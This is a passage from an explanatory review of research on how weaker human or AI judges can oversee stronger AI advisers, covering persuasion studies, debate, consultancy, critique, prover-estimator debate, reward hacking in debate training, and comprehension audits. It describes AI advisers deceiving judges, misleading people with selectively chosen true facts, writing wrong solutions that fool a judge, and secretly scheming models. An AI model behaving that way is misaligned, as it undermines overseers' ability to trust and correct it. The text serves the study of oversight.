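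The player in the second game was new to chess, and the advisers had ratings of about 1900 on the website they used. On move 22 a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player, worried about running out of time, took the rook at once. The program captured the player's queen in reply and gave checkmate 12 moves later. The player had also misunderstood the notation for moves several times, and did not know that there were two dishonest advisers.

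The organiser saw the first game as a hopeful sign, but had reservations. The gap in skill was smaller than planned, and the dishonest advisers had spent the first half giving mostly good advice to win the player's trust. An AI system might have many more chances to deceive people, and might need only one. The organiser blamed the decisive mistake in the second game on a shortage of time, and also noted the confusion about notation. The wider gap in skill seemed to matter too. The advisers couldn't discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued about general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good moves.

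One win in two games is compatible with almost any success rate, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The players, advisers and opponents also differed, so we can't conclude from these games that the wider gap caused the loss. The games are more useful as examples. A judge can do well without identifying the honest adviser if the dishonest ones give enough good advice to seem honest, and can also hear the correct warning and ignore it. Haste and confusion make the second game harder to interpret, but people who oversee AI systems will often be hurried and confused too.

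### How well AI systems persuade people

The dishonest chess advisers were amateurs at deception. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with highly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000.

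The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by only one point, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, an AI model raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

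The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Novices who judge a writer's knowledge by the number of specific statements, true or false, can be persuaded this way.

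When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The study also paid participants to read what a stranger wrote, and its questions were about policy, where a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who have not sat down for a debate. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while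 the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of such powerful persuasion outside experiments, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the technology.

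This is less reassuring about oversight, because an overseer who asks an AI system to justify its plan has chosen to read the argument, which makes the open conversation the closer comparison. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the analytical decisions. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

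Both options were defensible, so the specialists did not err by following the agent. But the coin toss had determined most of the analysis, and many of the specialists considered the resulting recommendation more their own than the agent's. A model that consistently favoured one kind of conclusion could influence many such analyses without making a false statement.

### Whether truth has an advantage

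Some people expect true answers to win such contests. True conclusions usually have more evidence behind them than false ones, and someone who invents evidence risks contradicting it later or contradicting something the judge already knows. If that advantage is large enough, more persuasive advisers should leave people better informed.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued either for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 and arguments for it raised belief by 13.6, so the true side was not detectably more persuasive on average.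 The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

Arguments against a theory did have some advantages beyond their average effect. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, where participants also drafted social media posts, arguments against a theory made people much less willing to post in favour of it, whereas arguments for it had little effect on what they would post. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake.

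In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to quiz questions with two options. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. With an AI model arguing for the right answer, they got 82.4% right, and with the model arguing for the wrong one, 55.1%. Accuracy fell by more than it rose, but people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Compared with working alone, honest persuasion reduced wrong answers by about 41%, and dishonest persuasion reduced right answers by about 22%.

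By that measure truth did better, but perhaps only because people who know the right answer are hard to talk out of it, while those who are wrong are often guessing. As the quiz went on, people also became more resistant to the model's false arguments, but not clearly to its true ones. Their resistance grew most after they had confidently rejected a wrong answer, so here again they were using what they already knew. When Jones and colleagues' participants were unsure of an answer, they gave in to false arguments about as readily as to true ones.

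An overseer who knows less than the adviser can't count on that protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Even a large initial advantage for truth may not last. In the example of the 20 drafts, right answers started out six times as likely as wrong ones to look convincing, but selection removed nearly all of that advantage.

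Limits on the adviser protected judges better than their own vigilance did. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for the conspiracy theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against them remained about as effective as before. The increase was small partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence, while three other leading models complied.

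Checking each statement would not have been enough, however. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with the unrestricted models, arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by about 11 points. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

A second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first, did reverse the effect, and belief fell below its starting level. This is encouraging for procedures such as debate, in which a second adviser has a reason to supply what the first one left out. But the experimenters had told participants that the first model had misled them, whereas in a real dispute each adviser can make that claim about the other.

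## Procedures for helping a weaker judge

Outside an experiment, nobody tells an overseer which adviser to distrust. AI safety researchers have therefore designed procedures to lead a judge to the right answer even when the advisers know more than the judge and one of them may be lying.

### Experiments with known answers

Researchers can test such a procedure only on questions whose right answers they know, which rules out the questions where it is most needed. Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching design, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had suggested in 2021, therefore uses questions that experts can already answer.

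Bowman and colleagues let non-experts talk to a language model about hard multiple-choice questions, which is about the simplest procedure possible. The non-experts did better than either the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a less encouraging reason for some of this success, which is that people answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. That fits this strategy, but they may also have talked longest about the hardest questions.

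Someone who knows 30% of the answers and copies the rest from a model that gets 60% of those right will score 72% without assessing any arguments. The person has no advantage over the model alone once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

### How the procedures work

In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions. This resembles ordinary training on human approval, in which people hear only the AI's own case. In open consultancy, a variant, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. Open consultancy is much harder to improve on, because a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 75% if the adviser is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy.

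*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent:

1. Two AI advisers, often copies of the same model, argue for opposing answers.
2. Each reads what the other has written and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If developers are using debate for training, they reward the winner.

Debate between two AIs rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The liar's opponent knows as much as the liar and earns a reward for exposing the lie, and the judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation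 and cites a software library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code. If every claim in an argument divides into ten smaller ones, three rounds are enough to narrow an argument with 1,000 parts to a single part.

*Critique* is simpler. One model answers, another says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws.

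*Decomposition* means splitting a task into parts that people can judge and then combining the verdicts. Debate is a selective form of it, since the judge examines only the disputed part. An overseer can also divide a task among specialists. A cardiologist may be able to say that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from such verdicts. Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and specialists rule out one wrong answer chosen at random. If the AI avoids the excluded answer in a share *q* of cases, then

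accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a wrong answer from the AI will match the excluded one a third of the time. An AI that picks the excluded answer in 5% of cases is therefore wrong in about 15%. At that error rate, the method needs more than three times as many verdicts as ordinary marking to reach the same precision. It estimates the AI's error rate but doesn't show which answers are wrong, and it requires a list of options that includes the right one.

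### Debates read by people

Early debate experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer questions about a long passage. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated a text hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks in which AI judges could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debaters can easily help a judge who cannot see a text by quoting it, but overseers of advanced AI will often have the relevant documents and not understand them.

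*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants picked a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Participants in the consultancy group instead questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. The researchers analysed 507 people's judgments across five experiments.

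At the start, participants also said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The false statements were written to fit the false general belief. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs, and randomly removed responses from any group that was too large. If nearly everyone had started with the right belief, a procedure that changed nobody's mind would have looked successful. A balanced group let them measure both how many people a debate corrected and how many it misled.

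| Procedure | Verdicts | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority of three judges | 72 | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, three votes weighted by confidence | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Part of the 16-point rise for single judges could have come from guessing, because these judges started below chance. Before the debate, the false statements had been tempting, especially to people with the false general belief, who picked the true statement only 20% of the time. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. These judges got 53 of 92 verdicts right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

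The judges' switches are better evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 debate judges who started with the wrong statement, 19 changed to the right one (35%), while only four of the 38 who started with the right one abandoned it (11%). In consultancy, 41% of those who started out wrong switched, and so did 44% of those who started out right. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The comparison with debate is rough, because 48 people in the consultancy group held the true general belief and 32 held the false one.

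An overseer could not rely on a single judge who is right 58% of the time to decide whether a plan is safe. Verdicts from such judges might still be useful for training, because developers combine thousands of them and random errors tend to cancel out, although errors that most judges share will not.

Adding judges helps about as much as you would expect from simple arithmetic. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 65% of the time. It would take about 130 such judges to reach 99%, and people who share a misconception don't make independent mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed the groups of three in the table afterwards, from people who had read the same debate, so the groups never met. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate in small groups did not improve judges' accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

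Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among people who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. This might stop working with debaters trained to win, because they would also learn to make judges confident. Opus 4.5 was only instructed to argue for a side.

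### Overseers who expect the AI to be right

Judges in a debate experiment usually don't know which answer the model would have given, but an overseer normally does, and also knows that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether people in the overseer's position can still find the model's mistakes.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to it, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers.

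Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the rest, which was not a clear difference, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Across both groups, people answered correctly in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. A more capable or deliberately deceptive model would probably contradict itself less.

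The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the subject online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list answered 73% of the test questions correctly, and those without it answered 74% correctly. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the questions on GPT-4's lists were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

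The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. A freelancer who confirmed one detail in GPT-4's answer may have taken this as support for its conclusion.

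Another possible explanation is that the online sources that are easiest to find are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and would have misled even people who had never seen its answer. Testing which explanation is right would require a large group that did the same research first and saw the answer afterwards. Ten people who did research without any AI help also averaged 73%, but that is too few to tell. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

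After 20 minutes of research, the freelancers were no more accurate than they would have been if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy with a leading AI model. Carro and colleagues' experiment is not such a test, because their consultant argued for an assigned answer.

### When the judge is also an AI

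Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like a weaker AI model to judge a stronger one. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The small model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate.

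The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief, to make them more like the mistaken people. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. This result is hard to interpret, because a model told to hold a belief may keep arguing for it just because of the instruction. Panels of AI judges did no better overall. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

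Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which an AI judge does benefit. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

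In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. These judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and about as many of the right ones, so their discernment rose by roughly the same amount. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

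The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one of the pairs where the critic didn't help, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said. A second consultant did not help in the programming pairs where Elasky and colleagues tried one, and further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique changed almost nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test whether both conditions hold on questions with known answers before relying on a critic.

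More accurate verdicts help training only if they stay accurate while the model learns to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge simply read each solution and scored it, the scores kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, an example of *reward hacking*.

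In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
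| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the weaker judge alone and training with the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more important because developers who don't have the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and wouldn't know when to stop training.

This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end with a player exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players. In mathematics, developers can easily spot a critic that wins against right and wrong solutions alike. On an open research question, they might not be able to tell a critic that exploits the judge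 from one that is usually right. Another drawback of the limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

### Arguments with no flaw that anyone can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point to the mistake in the other side's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims. At least one of these is false, but nobody can work out which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

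Suppose a dishonest debater says that a 1,000-digit number is prime, and divides this into a million smaller claims, each that the number has no factors in a particular range. The honest debater can run a standard test showing that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone has. The honest debater therefore knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false, but not which. If they challenge one at random, they will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

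In this example the honest debater could show the judge the test. In a long argument that an AI system is safe, the honest debater may have no such test to show, only a well-founded suspicion that something is wrong. The judge can't side with anyone who expresses a suspicion, because a dishonest debater could claim to suspect a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is to change who has to find the mistake. Their *prover-estimator debate* works as follows:

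1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator doesn't have to know where a flaw is to count it against the prover. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can give the argument's claims low probabilities, and the prover has no reliable way to show that any particular probability is wrong.

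Under the paper's assumptions, an honest prover can win with a sound argument, and an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The first result requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. An argument with 50 independent steps that must all be true is unstable. If each step is 99% likely, the conclusion is 61% likely, but at 98% per step it is only 36% likely. An argument from many overlapping tests of a program can be stable because it doesn't depend on any one of them. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the procedure rejects the answer, which is a safe mistake but could rule out a lot of useful work.

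An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people judge the final small claims correctly. Their guarantee applies once both AIs play the game about as well as they can, and training may not get that far. It also covers only almost all questions, which may not be enough if a single wrong answer could be catastrophic.

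### When experts disagree about the parts

Many parts of a safety argument can't be checked as quickly as a library's version number, which takes a minute. AI companies hope to use AI agents to research how to make the next generation of models safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

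Such research would ultimately produce an estimate of how likely a new model is to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the model a real opportunity to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much an experiment on a small misbehaving model reveals about a much larger one. Experts can reasonably disagree about this, and they may all be wrong.

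Debate and decomposition rely on a person being able to judge each part correctly once the parts are small enough. If experts disagree about a part, the judge is left with a smaller question they still can't answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody yet knows how often this is true of safety research.

Putting the parts back together is also difficult, because separate findings may depend on the same assumption. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and ten studies all report good results. Each study had an 80% chance of reporting a good result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave,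 in which case each would have an 80% chance of reporting a good result even if the model were unsafe. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%. A judge who checked the studies one by one could miss this problem, because each study may have been done properly.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on later correction, because it might come only after a company has released a dangerous model. Researchers can test a method many times on weaker models, but a method that passes those tests could still fail on a model more capable than its overseers. To measure the problem, Bowkis and colleagues propose having non-experts and AI agents work on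 finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to have learned the results.

### Testing whether researchers understand the work

If people cannot yet check all of an AI's research, a company can at least find out whether the people who approve it understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal work choose a piece of research or code, sometimes at random and sometimes because there are signs that nobody reviewed it carefully.
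2. At short notice, they question the people responsible for it, who may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer.
3. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the decisions behind them, at least one of these people must be able to give a good explanation.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to pause development of that work and the release of anything that depends on it until someone understands it.

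The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding rather than every case of it. If people would fail on a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes with evidence of AI use and by 54% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are reading less closely but doesn't prove it, because the amount of code also grew a great deal, and long, repetitive code may need fewer comments per line.

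Nobody fully understands how large AI models work, so Bodkin and colleagues require people to explain only how they built and tested a model, not why the trained model behaves as it does. That makes the audits feasible, but it leaves out some of what matters most for safety. For example, a team could explain every line of its training code and still not know whether the resulting model is scheming.

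Researchers might also cram for an audit, so they would get little notice, and the questions would be about what they understood when they approved the work. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might be lenient, so Bodkin and colleagues want outside supervision of the auditors and, ideally, a legal ban on companies choosing their own. To keep people from hiding what they don't know, a failed audit wouldn't affect anyone's performance review. Competition could still push companies to weaken the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be common rules for all companies.

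Some people would rather have AI systems review the work than slow it down until humans understand it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can help, but should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. This requirement is too strict for work with a precise specification, such as a formal proof, because a good checker is more reliable than a person who understands the argument. The requirement is more reasonable for designing an experiment or interpreting its results, where no such checker exists.

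A harder problem is that researchers may have learned their explanation from the AI that did the work. In the causal-inference trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, most specialists later justified their choices with the agent's arguments. Researchers who do this could pass an audit by repeating an explanation that is clear but wrong. Auditors can make this less likely by asking them for predictions that can be tested.

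No AI company has tried comprehension audits, and the grading standards are still rough. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a trial at one leading company, in which a failed audit would require a response but would not stop any work.
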